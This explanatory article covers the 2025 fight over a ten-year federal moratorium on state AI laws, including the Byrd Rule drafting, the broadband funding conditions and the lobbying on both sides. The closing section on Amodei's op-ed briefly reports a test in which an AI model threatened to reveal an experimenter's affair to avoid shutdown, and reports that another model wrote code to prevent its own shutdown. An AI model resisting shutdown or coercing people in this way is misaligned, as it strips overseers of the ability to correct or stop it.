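# Lobbying for and against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

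## What the moratorium would have done and how it reached the Senate

In May and June 2025, the United States Congress considered a clause that would have stopped states, cities and counties from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence (AI) for ten years. Both supporters and opponents called it the moratorium. House Republicans put it into H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending bill that carried much of President Trump's domestic agenda. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214 (Sullivan, 2025, *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause*). Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the clause several times so that it could pass under the Senate's budget rules. The Senate struck it from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to the law blog Inside Privacy.

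### Preemption with and without a federal rule

Under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws. Lawyers call this preemption, or express preemption when Congress names the state laws it overrides. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a set of questions and answers sympathetic to the proposal, classed the moratorium as express preemption.

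When Congress overrides state rules, it usually replaces them with a federal one, as it did with food labelling in 1990. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, notes that the Clean Air Act instead sets a federal minimum and lets states go further. The moratorium included neither kind of federal standard for AI. Companies would have been free of state AI rules for ten years, subject only to general law and existing federal law.

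The moratorium had precedents, but they were narrower. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a newsletter article critical of the proposal, maintained that Congress had never really blocked state laws without putting a federal rule in their place. Frazier and Thierer offered counterexamples. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped certain state taxes on internet access and online commerce without creating a federal tax to replace them. But these laws dealt with one industry or one kind of tax, an objection the Center for American Progress makes to the tax example in particular. The moratorium would have left a much larger area without a replacement rule, because it would have applied in every industry that uses AI.

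### From a think tank to the House bill

The idea appears to go back to Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank partly funded by Google and Amazon. In May 2024, when Colorado had just become the first state to enact a comprehensive AI law and California was working on a bill for the most powerful models, Thierer proposed that Congress declare a "learning period". There would be no new general-purpose AI regulator, licensing schemes or open-ended liability for algorithms during this period, and Congress would preempt state and local rules that got in the way of a national market. Thierer argued that this would give small firms and open-source developers time to grow, and policymakers time to find out which problems needed regulation. Thierer accepted that some traditional state matters, including education, insurance and law enforcement, would need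 carve-outs.

Preemption next appeared in a 273-page report that a bipartisan House task force on AI, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, published on 17 December 2024. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) summarised the report. Preemption of state law was one of its 15 subjects, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Bipartisan House Task Force on AI releases report with AI innovation principles*. Jason Van Beek, a former Senate aide who lobbied against the moratorium for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, told Obsolete that the idea, paired with a strong federal standard, may first have gained traction in this report. Obernolte still wanted both in February 2025, when he told a technology conference, "We can't preempt something with nothing". Several large technology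 companies soon asked for preemption in their comments on the White House's planned AI Action Plan.

On 3 April 2025 Thierer wrote to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which was collecting views on privacy and AI. Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, counted more than 900 AI bills across the country in the first three months of the year, compared with 743 in all of 2024. In the letter, Thierer called full preemption of state barriers the best outcome but doubted that Congress could agree on what a federal framework should contain. A moratorium, Thierer wrote, "offers a way out of this predicament". Congress could pause state regulation first and settle the federal rules later, or never. On 14 May the committee approved its part of the budget bill, which included a moratorium.

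The House bill restricted the states more than Thierer's original sketch had, but it left Congress and the federal agencies free to regulate. Thierer had wanted to hold back new federal rules as well. He had written mainly about future rules, whereas the bill also covered existing laws and had no exception for insurance or education.

### What the House text blocked and spared

Section 43201 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 1* would have barred states and their political subdivisions from enforcing, for ten years, any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. "Automated decision system", the broadest of these terms, covered any computation, including ordinary statistical modelling, that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making".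 Even an old program that ranks job applicants would have qualified.

The exemptions protected state laws that remove obstacles to AI, for example by speeding up permits. They also protected generally applicable laws, which cover conduct whether or not AI is involved, if those laws treated AI the same as other systems doing a comparable job. Fees had to be reasonable and cost-based. States could keep enforcing any provision that carries a criminal penalty. But the drafting was poor. The House joined the conditions on helping AI, equal treatment and fees with "and". Read literally, this meant a law had to meet all three, and an ordinary consumer-protection law would fail the first because its purpose is not to help AI. Frazier and Thierer assumed such laws would survive. A court might well have agreed, but the text could also have supported a challenge.

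The moratorium would almost certainly have prohibited Colorado's 2024 AI law, according to *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*, an analysis by the government-relations firm MultiState. The law places disclosure and documentation duties on companies that develop or use AI and makes them liable for violations. California's Consumer Privacy Act would mostly have stayed in force because, as Frazier and Thierer explain, it applies to businesses according to their revenue and the amount of personal data they handle, whatever technology they use. But MultiState expected the moratorium to block consumers' right under the act to opt out of automated profiling, because that part singles out automated decisions.

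The number of laws at stake depended on how broadly one read the text. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed the moratorium, counted about 200, which Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reported as a minimum. Public Citizen's preliminary *List of State AI and Tech Protections Impacted by Cruz Moratorium* drew its examples largely from Republican states, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act against AI imitations of musicians, a Utah law on AI in health care and finance, and a North Dakota rule that a human must review an insurer's AI decisions on treatment. Public Citizen read the text broadly throughout. It listed a Kentucky law on the state government's own use of AI, a type of law that MultiState expected to survive, and bans on deepfake pornography, many of which are criminal laws. The House text would have exempted those criminal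 laws, but Public Citizen was analysing Cruz's Senate version, which no longer had that exemption.

### Why Cruz needed the broadband money

H.R. 1 was a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. Most other bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and the Republicans had 53 seats. Reconciliation bills must follow the Byrd Rule, which bars provisions that have no effect on the budget, or whose effect on it is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, advises on whether a provision complies, and the Senate needs 60 votes to keep one that does not.

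The House version tied the moratorium only weakly to federal spending. It placed the moratorium beside a $500 million grant to the Commerce Department to modernise its own computer systems with commercial AI. Proponents argued that state regulation might hinder that spending, but it is hard to see how a Colorado law on hiring software, for example, would do so.

To satisfy the Byrd Rule, Cruz made the moratorium a condition of a federal grant. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), a memo from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the rule allows a provision that is a "necessary term or condition" of spending. A promise not to enforce AI laws can be a term of a grant, but Cruz needed money that goes to states. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD) was already paying for internet connections in underserved areas from a $42.45 billion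 fund. The Commerce Department had obligated all of it, meaning it had legally committed a share to each state. Most states could not yet spend their share because the department still had to approve their final plans.

### Four weeks of drafts

Cruz published a first draft on 5 June, and TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) gives the full text. The draft added $500 million to BEAD, which states could also use for AI infrastructure, and barred the Commerce Department from committing any BEAD money to a state that broke the moratorium. It also let the department "deobligate", or take back, money it had already awarded, as Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) pointed out the next day. A state that enforced an AI law therefore risked its share of both the new $500 million and the original $42.45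 billion, although Axios (2025) described the penalty as the loss of the $500 million. Refusing the new money would not have protected a state, because the moratorium applied to every state eligible for BEAD.

Withholding the new $500 million would put much less pressure on a state than withholding its original BEAD money. Obsolete compared Montana and New York, which were due to receive similar BEAD totals, equal to about 22 percent of Montana's state budget and 0.3 percent of New York's. If the Commerce Department had divided the new money in the same proportions as the old fund, each state would have received a little over 1 percent of its original allocation. That is about a quarter of one percent of Montana's budget and less than a hundredth of one percent of New York's. Either state could have turned down the new money without much difficulty, but only New York could have easily absorbed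 the loss of its original funding.

The two percentages may be based on different definitions of a state budget. Obsolete does not give the budget figures behind them, but together they imply that New York's budget is more than 70 times Montana's, although New York has only about 18 times as many people. A consistent definition would probably narrow the gap between the percentages, but Montana would still be far more exposed than New York, and so would other rural states, many of them Republican.

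On 21 June the parliamentarian found that the moratorium complied with the Byrd Rule, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Parliamentarian Rules in Favor of AI Moratorium* (2025). The ruling surprised even people who had spent decades in the Senate. Four days later Cruz's committee released revised text, which renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and applied it only to states that received new BEAD commitments after the bill became law. The committee insisted that the arrangement was voluntary, since a state that took none of the $500 million had no conditions to meet. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, answered that the text still held $42 billion "hostage", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025).

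Much of the text supported Cantwell's position. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, agreed with Cruz that the funding condition covered only new money, but the power to take money back had no such limit. A state that accepted even a small part of the $500 million and then broke the moratorium, even unintentionally, could lose its whole BEAD award. A state that refused the new money faced less risk, but if the Commerce Department withdrew its old award for some other reason, such as poor performance, the state could get the money back only by accepting the moratorium.

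The Center for American Progress went further in *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025). It argued that every state would have to certify compliance in its regular BEAD reports, and that the Commerce Department could hold up a state's final plan until the state gave in. This reading relied more on how officials might behave, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had just given it some support by posting that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI", which a voluntary scheme could not guarantee.

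The same uncertainty led the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, to reopen her ruling. Cruz and Cantwell met her on the evening of 25 June, and Cantwell said the next day that MacDonough had asked for a rewrite, according to The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'*. According to a source in Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025), the problem was which pot of money the text tied to the moratorium. This was decisive under the Byrd Rule because a condition on the new $500 million could count as a term of new spending, while a new condition on the $42.45 billion that Congress had provided years before would be AI policy with no new spending behind it.

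Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025), citing a statement by Senate Democrats, reported that MacDonough cleared the provision again on 27 June, provided that its conditions applied only to the new $500 million. Under the text as updated by 28 June, a state that declined the new money risked nothing, according to Cruz. But Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that a state that took the money and then enforced an AI law could still lose its existing award too. Cantwell still objected when Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed on a further amendment on 29 June. She argued that Lutnick could refuse to approve a state's broadband plan until the state accepted the new money, and the moratorium with it.

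The Senate text barred participating states from enforcing AI laws, and it did not make the loss of funds the sole remedy for violations. Bullock and Arnold noted that the Supreme Court, in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), had let airlines use similar wording in the Airline Deregulation Act to block state enforcement. An AI company could probably have done the same. If so, a governor who accepted a few million dollars for broadband would have given every AI company in the state a defence in court that remained available under the next governor.

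## The companies, investors and business groups in favour

When the White House collected comments on its planned AI Action Plan in March 2025, most technology companies asked for something narrower than the clause the House passed two months later. Congress can write a national standard without overriding state laws, or it can override them on only one subject, such as the development of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The moratorium went well beyond both options. Supporters often presented arguments for a national standard as arguments for the moratorium.

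### What they asked for in March

The request closest to the moratorium came from TechNet, a trade association whose members, according to Obsolete, include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic. TechNet (2025) asked the federal government to impose a moratorium on state laws about the development of frontier models "until national standards are adopted". It also wanted states to be able to address high-risk consumer products where existing law had gaps. The House clause covered those products too, and would have expired on a fixed date whether or not Congress had adopted standards.

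Lehane (2025), who signed OpenAI's submission as its vice president for global affairs, proposed a voluntary partnership under the Commerce Department. Companies that joined would help the government test frontier models and track their risks. In return, they would get classified intelligence on threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from state rules on frontier-model security. Lehane's example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, reported that OpenAI did not want federal legislation. But overriding state law takes an act of Congress, as Lehane acknowledged in a footnote, so OpenAI's proposal needed legislation to restrain the states even though its own dealings with the federal government would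 stay voluntary.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation* (2025) called for preemption of state laws that "affect frontier AI models" and for a national framework focused on national security. That wording could cover many state laws, since many consumer products run on frontier models. Meyer noted that Google accepted that the federal government might regulate particular uses of AI, provided it did not hold developers responsible when others misused their models.

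The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wanted the federal government to lead on regulating AI models and the states to police harmful conduct within their borders (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025, *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*). The firm's full submission, which Obsolete quotes, asked for a federal law to preempt "state-specific restrictions on model development". Tennessee's ELVIS Act would probably have survived under this proposal because it concerns how people use AI, but Public Citizen expected the moratorium to block it.

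Meta made the broadest request, asking for preemption of state laws that "conflict with the Administration’s pro-innovation agenda". Almost any restriction on AI could fit that description. But state law was a secondary issue for Meta in March. According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, the company spent most of its submission defending its freedom to release models that anyone can download.

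Obsolete found that Amazon complained of a "growing patchwork" of state rules without explicitly asking for preemption, and that Microsoft did not raise the subject. IBM went further and wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). So did Uber and JPMorgan Chase, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*.

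### Lobbying through other organisations

Obsolete recounts a Politico report from May in which an AI company's representative described a split between firms that wanted no state regulation and firms that were comfortable with some. OpenAI's leaders kept their public remarks in June fairly general. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, who had urged Congress to regulate AI in 2023, told a live recording of the *Hard Fork* podcast that a patchwork across the states "would probably be a real mess". He still wanted some regulation, preferably adaptable and aimed at risky capabilities, but doubted that lawmakers could keep up, since the technology might change faster than a rulemaking process that took several years. His complaint about differing state rules supports a national standard, but does little to support blocking state laws for a decade without one. OpenAI's Lehane posted in support of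 preemption on LinkedIn about a week before the Senate vote.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) reported on 25 June that most companies left lobbying for the moratorium itself to trade associations such as the Chamber of Commerce and INCOMPAS. INCOMPAS represents Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, along with smaller data, energy and infrastructure companies. Its chief executive, the former congressman Chip Pickering, lobbied for the ten-year ban on the members' behalf, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*, which relays a Financial Times investigation. INCOMPAS was therefore lobbying the Senate for the ban in June on behalf of Amazon and Microsoft, which had not asked for preemption in March.

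Membership of an association is weak evidence of a company's own view. Anthropic, for example, belonged to TechNet but opposed the moratorium. There is better evidence for Microsoft, whose head of US government affairs, Fred Humphries, publicly warned against "50 conflicting approaches to AI safety and security". Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) described the measure as the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta.

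The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) endorsed the ten-year moratorium outright in a letter to the Senate's leaders on 9 June. Five other national associations signed it, representing career colleges, independent oil producers, meat companies, wholesalers and makers of food equipment. So did about 180 state and local business groups from 44 states. No AI developer signed, and neither did TechNet or INCOMPAS. The local signers included the chambers of Cupertino and Mountain View, where Apple and Google have their headquarters, as well as those of Opelika, Alabama, and Keokuk, Iowa. This geographic range gave senators a reason to think employers in their own states wanted the moratorium. The signers wrote that AI would deliver growth only with a "predictable and consistent national standard", but expected Congress to adopt rules during the pause only "as necessary".

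Startup founders were more insistent that federal rules should follow a moratorium. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2025), a collection of letters from a hearing on 21 May, 37 founders of small AI companies supported a moratorium as "an opportunity for a reset". The founders, from places such as Tulsa, Huntsville and El Paso as well as San Francisco, hoped Congress would quickly bring everyone together to write clear standards.

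The committee's Republicans also submitted a letter from the Arizona Technology Council, which asked for a national framework but did not mention a moratorium. A letter from Colorado business groups ends with the same sentence, so the two letters probably came from a shared template. Counting the letters would therefore overestimate support for the moratorium.

American Edge, an advocacy group that has received tens of millions of dollars from Meta, told Punchbowl News that it was spending seven figures on cable and digital advertisements for the moratorium, according to Obsolete. Its recent advertisements featured American manufacturers who use AI, one of whom warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand".

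The Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, made much of the public case for the moratorium. Neil Chilson, its head of AI policy and a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, was one of the moratorium's most vocal defenders. The institute does not disclose its donors, though Chilson told Politico that they included "Silicon Valley and Austin types". When Republican governors objected to the moratorium, the institute's published response omitted the risk to a state's existing broadband award, a serious omission for a governor deciding whether to accept the new money.

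### The White House and the question of who drove the provision

Three senior Trump administration officials backed the moratorium, including David Sacks and Michael Kratsios. Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, called it the "correct small government position" and wanted moderate federal regulation. Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that a patchwork of state laws had "significant downsides" and that a national standard would help smaller companies. But a spokesperson for his office told Bloomberg Government that it had "not been involved" in conversations about the bill.

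Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick joined the social media campaign on 25 June and called the ban essential for staying ahead of America's adversaries. His support mattered more in practice because his department controlled the broadband money. On the same day, Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, urged Republicans to keep the clause, and Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, shared posts in favour of it.

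An anonymous lobbyist told Obsolete that Andreessen Horowitz, more than the largest technology companies, was behind the provision. The lobbyist said the firm had less experience in Washington and asked for exactly what it wanted, while the larger companies wanted the same thing but feared that asking for it would look greedy. An anonymous consultant who advised opponents of the moratorium, however, recalled that several technology companies facing state bills coordinated the effort, partly to make other states hesitate. The consultant agreed that Andreessen Horowitz and Meta fought state AI safety rules most aggressively.

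Jason Van Beek, the Future of Life Institute's lobbyist, said on the record only that Andreessen Horowitz and other technology lobbyists were "certainly pushing" preemption. Andreessen Horowitz did not answer Obsolete's request for comment. The firm's relatively narrow submission in March somewhat weakens the lobbyist's story, while Andreessen's posts in June support it. The firm clearly supported the provision, but nobody has shown that it got the clause into the House bill.

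### What the lobbying totals can and cannot show

Eight technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to Minkin's *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, an analysis for the advocacy group Issue One that links the spending to the moratorium. Meta spent $13.8 million of this, more than it had in the first half of any earlier year. But the total also includes $5.4 million from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which was fighting a law that would force it to sell the app.

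Federal filings list the subjects a company lobbied on but give only one spending total for all of them. The figures below, which Axios collected, therefore don't show how much companies spent lobbying for the moratorium.

| Company | January–March 2025 | April–June 2025 | Some subjects of the second-quarter lobbying |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Meta | $8.0 million | $5.8 million | AI, misinformation, digital trade, children's online safety |
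| Anthropic | $360,000 | $910,000 | AI provisions in the reconciliation bill, competition with China, export controls |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $650,000 | $790,000 | Digital assets, anti-money-laundering proposals |
| OpenAI (for-profit company) | $560,000 | $620,000 | AI, copyright |

OpenAI's nonprofit parent spent another $150,000 in the second quarter. Meta, one of the moratorium's main supporters, spent less while Congress was debating it than in the previous three months. Anthropic, which was lobbying against the moratorium, increased its spending the most of the four companies. These totals also don't show how much American Edge, INCOMPAS and the Chamber of Commerce spent on the issue.

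### Differing laws or conflicting laws

Supporters usually measured the patchwork of state AI laws by the number of bills. TechNet cited nearly 700 in 2024, Lehane cited 781 in the first months of 2025, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was citing more than 1,000 by June. But most bills fail, and companies have to comply only with those that become law. Even Public Citizen's broad count found only about 200 laws at risk from the moratorium.

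The Chamber and Microsoft both called state rules "conflicting". Obsolete publicly asked the moratorium's supporters to name two AI laws with incompatible requirements. Chilson replied that state legislation used 57 different definitions of AI, but did not produce a case in which obeying one law meant breaking another. Colorado's AI law makes companies keep hiring data so that they can prove they did not discriminate, which could conflict with California's privacy law, which lets people have their data deleted. However, California's law allows a company to keep data that another law requires it to hold. Obsolete concluded that state laws differ but do not conflict, and that companies usually cope by following the strictest one.

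Obsolete's argument about the word "conflicting" is stronger, but laws that differ without conflicting also cost companies money. A company that faces 57 definitions must work out which of them cover its product. The Chamber also argued that if companies build a single national product to satisfy the strictest state, people in states that chose not to regulate get the restricted product as well. That argument does not depend on the laws contradicting each other, and Obsolete's own description of how companies behave supports it.

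The moratorium would have dealt with that problem by making states that wanted rules accept the choice of states that wanted none. A national standard would also override some states' preferences, but Congress would at least have to decide what the rules should be.

### The cost to small firms

The argument about small firms is partly right, since a fixed legal cost weighs more on a company with ten employees than on Google. Ramaswamy and colleagues noted that some startups have no lawyer at all. The Chamber cited its own 2024 report, in which a quarter of small-business owners said that legal or compliance worries kept them from using AI tools. But those worries may not have been about state AI laws. They could just as well have concerned copyright or customer data, and Colorado had passed its AI law only a few months before the report.

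Engine, a nonprofit that represents startups, told the House Energy and Commerce Committee that the European Union's AI Act was estimated to cost a company more than $200,000 at the start and nearly $80,000 a year afterwards. An early-stage startup has about $50,000 a month, so the initial cost would use up about four months of its money. The estimates date from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the final law, and they do not measure the cost of any American state's rules.

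Engine's figures on privacy are more relevant. It reported that startups pay between $15,000 and $60,000 each time a state adds or changes a privacy law. This is reasonable evidence that a patchwork of state laws can be expensive. But the moratorium would have left most general privacy laws in force, so startups would still have faced those costs.

The small-firm argument also fits poorly with what the large companies had requested in March. SB 1047, the bill Lehane wanted protection from, would have applied mainly to the largest developers. A startup that sells hiring software has more reason to worry about a law like Colorado's. Congress could have helped such a startup with a size threshold or a narrower form of preemption, without freeing Meta and Google from state AI laws.

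A company that is free of state AI rules for ten years has little reason to accept federal ones in the meantime, which weakens any argument from supporters that Congress would use the temporary pause to write something better. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047 and had an interest in the dispute, had already doubted in 2024 that Congress would act, because companies gave similar warnings about a patchwork of state laws before California passed its privacy law in 2018, and six years later Congress still had not passed a national one. He blamed the same companies for blocking federal bills while telling states to wait for them.

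### Competition with China

Lehane gave the most detailed version of the argument about China. He argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, so they burden OpenAI while rivals such as DeepSeek escape. He added that they might also reduce the training data available to American developers. Pickering said the race against China was as important a reason for the moratorium as American leadership, and Cruz's committee put beating China in the title of its fact sheet.

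Obsolete answered that China regulates AI far more strictly than the United States does. In June 2025, for example, Chinese chatbots switched off image recognition during the national college entrance exams to prevent cheating. Yet according to estimates Obsolete reports, Chinese developers had cut the American lead from years to months. This shows that a country can regulate AI and still advance quickly, although Chinese companies might have advanced faster with fewer rules.

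Lehane's enforcement argument against state rules applies equally to the national standard that Google, TechNet and the startup founders said they wanted, because a federal law would also be harder to enforce against a company in China than against one in California.

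## The child-safety groups, state officials, AI safety organisations and Anthropic against

Many of the moratorium's opponents wanted Congress to write national rules for AI, but objected to it suspending the states' rules first with nothing to replace them. The Teamsters, Republican governors and Anthropic shared this objection, although they had different reasons and would have written very different national rules.

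### Children's advocates and the civil society letter

At the 21 May hearing where startup founders asked for a "reset", Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put 22 documents into the record. One was a joint letter to House leaders from Encode, a youth-led group that works on AI safety; Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children; Common Sense Media, which reviews films and apps for parents; and the Young People's Alliance.

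The Democrats also submitted an Associated Press article about a lawsuit alleging that an AI chatbot had pushed a teenager to kill himself. The case illustrated the danger to children, but it was a weaker example of what the moratorium would do, because lawsuits over a death usually rest on general law such as negligence, which the moratorium was supposed to leave in place. The moratorium would more clearly have blocked new state laws written for chatbots that talk to children, like the bill Common Sense Media was sponsoring in California at the time.

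The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, warned that the moratorium would override laws against pornographic deepfakes, including deepfakes of children, in both Republican and Democratic states. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee published its statement in *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, one of their two lists of objections. The warning applied mainly to Cruz's version, which had dropped the exemption for criminal laws.

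Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organised a broader letter from more than 140 civil society organisations. The Senate Commerce Committee's second list, *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, quotes the letter's answer to the claim that rules slow innovation. The signers argued that people adopted earlier technologies, such as the car, more readily because the law held companies responsible for harm. But Congress has set national safety standards for cars since 1966, so the example supports regulation in general more than state regulation in particular.

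### Civil rights groups, unions and trial lawyers

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, was more concerned with the decisions that software makes about people. It called the clause a "10-year get out of jail free card" in its *Center for Civil Rights and Technology Letter Opposing 10-year State AI Moratorium* (2025). The coalition wanted a federal law that would make companies assess any system they use for important decisions, tell people when such a system affects them, and give them a remedy when it goes wrong. Companies would also have to submit to independent audits and limit the data they collect. Such a law would be a national standard too, but Meta and Andreessen Horowitz would be unlikely to lobby for it.

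The coalition changed its examples after Cruz tied the moratorium to broadband. In May it had warned that people could use AI to manipulate elections. In a later statement, which the Senate Commerce Committee quotes, it replaced that example with non-consensual intimate images and objected to using broadband money as a "bargaining chip". It kept its warnings about health care and scams almost word for word. The new example was probably more persuasive to Republican senators, who had recently supported the Take It Down Act, a federal law against such images.

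The Teamsters union called the moratorium "a disaster for communities and working people". It had campaigned for state laws requiring a human driver in self-driving lorries, which the moratorium would probably have blocked. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate concentration, said that technology companies were also using international trade agreements to attack nearly 50 passed or proposed state policies on AI and children's online safety.

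The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, made the most sweeping legal claim. It said the text would block lawsuits by anyone an AI system had injured, defrauded or discriminated against, including suits over children's deaths. Trial lawyers had an obvious interest in keeping those suits. Their claim depended on the exemption for generally applicable laws failing, which the House bill's careless drafting made possible but not likely.

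### State officials and the broadband money

Forty state attorneys general wrote to the leaders of both chambers of Congress in May. The attorneys general, who enforce the state laws at risk, called the moratorium "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts" to prevent known harms, and noted that some of those laws had been in force for many years.

On 3 June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states asked the Senate to remove the clause. The signers were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* (2025). The lead signers were Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina Republican, and Liz Larson, a South Dakota Democrat. The legislators argued that states could respond to new problems faster than Congress, and that Congress could learn from state laws. They also pointed out that Congress had failed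 for years to act on privacy and the harms of social media, so a promise of federal AI rules did little to reassure them.

The signers were a small share of the roughly 7,400 state legislators in the United States. Encode, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Transparency Coalition helped to organise the letter. Two of these groups had also signed the children's letter, so counting letters exaggerates the number of independent opponents. The same problem applies to the business groups' letters. The party split is better evidence because it showed Republican senators that opposition in their own states was not confined to Democrats.

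The Transparency Coalition also publicised a poll that found wide bipartisan support for "commonsense AI laws". This is weak evidence of opposition to the moratorium, because people who support such laws could want Congress, rather than the states, to write them.

Seventeen Republican governors, more than half of the party's total, also objected in late June. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led the effort. The governors said Congress was "burying" the provision in a budget bill "without a thoughtful public debate", which they called the antithesis of what the country's founders had envisioned. Guffey asked the Washington Post whether it was "really constitutional" to take away a state's right to protect its citizens. The Supremacy Clause probably does allow Congress to do this, so the appeal to states' rights was stronger politically than legally, especially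 when it came from governors who supported the rest of Trump's bill.

The attorneys general and the legislators wrote before Cruz published his broadband condition on 5 June, so they argued only about state powers. Cruz needed the condition to satisfy the Byrd Rule, but it gave opponents a second argument and made his proposal harder to defend to the states. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which represents legislatures under both parties, warned that the provision "risks disrupting critical infrastructure investments" in communities and small businesses. Public Citizen said that states faced an "impossible choice" between protecting residents and connecting them to the internet. This argument could persuade a senator who had no opinion on AI, particularly one from a rural state that depended heavily on the broadband money.

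### What the AI safety organisations argued

Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and the Future of Life Institute worry about AI causing a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute is best known for a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Van Beek, its lobbyist, had worked for John Thune, who by 2025 was the Senate majority leader.

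Very little of the public campaign these groups helped run was about catastrophe. In its statement in the Senate Commerce Committee list, Encode warned of deepfake pornography and scams aimed at older people. The legislators' letter, which Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation helped organise, covered online threats to young people, AI-generated scams, and problems facing workers and creators.

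These subjects could win over senators who thought catastrophic risk was science fiction, and they matched the laws that states had already passed. In June 2025 no state had a law in force on catastrophic risks from frontier models, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the year before. For the safety organisations, the moratorium's effect on future laws therefore mattered more than its effect on existing ones. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require frontier developers to disclose how they manage such risks, and the moratorium would almost certainly have made all three unenforceable.

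### Amodei's article in the New York Times

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued from catastrophic risk in a New York Times opinion article on 5 June, the same day as Cruz's first draft. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* recounts his opening example, a test in which Anthropic's own model threatened to send evidence of an experimenter's affair to the man's wife unless he gave up plans to shut it down. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Warns 'All Bets Are Off' in 10 Years* (2025), Amodei added that OpenAI's o3 model had reportedly written code to prevent its own shutdown and Google had acknowledged that a Gemini model was getting closer to being able to help with cyberattacks.

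Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, told Reason that the blackmail test was "very contrived", because nobody has to ask an AI system's permission to turn it off. Anthropic had staged the situation, so the result is weak evidence of how often a model would behave this way in ordinary use. It better supported the narrower point that developers learn things about their models that the public would want to know. Anthropic chose to publish the result, but no federal law required it or its competitors to do so.

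Amodei conceded that inconsistent state laws could burden companies and hurt the United States in its competition with China. But he called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He thought AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". If he was right, Congress could have repealed the moratorium early, but only by passing a new law, probably over the opposition of companies that benefited from the moratorium.

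Without a federal plan, Amodei continued, the country would get "the worst of both worlds", with "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". The children's groups and legislators made the same objection. It was the hardest one for the moratorium's supporters to answer, because several of them also said they wanted a national standard.

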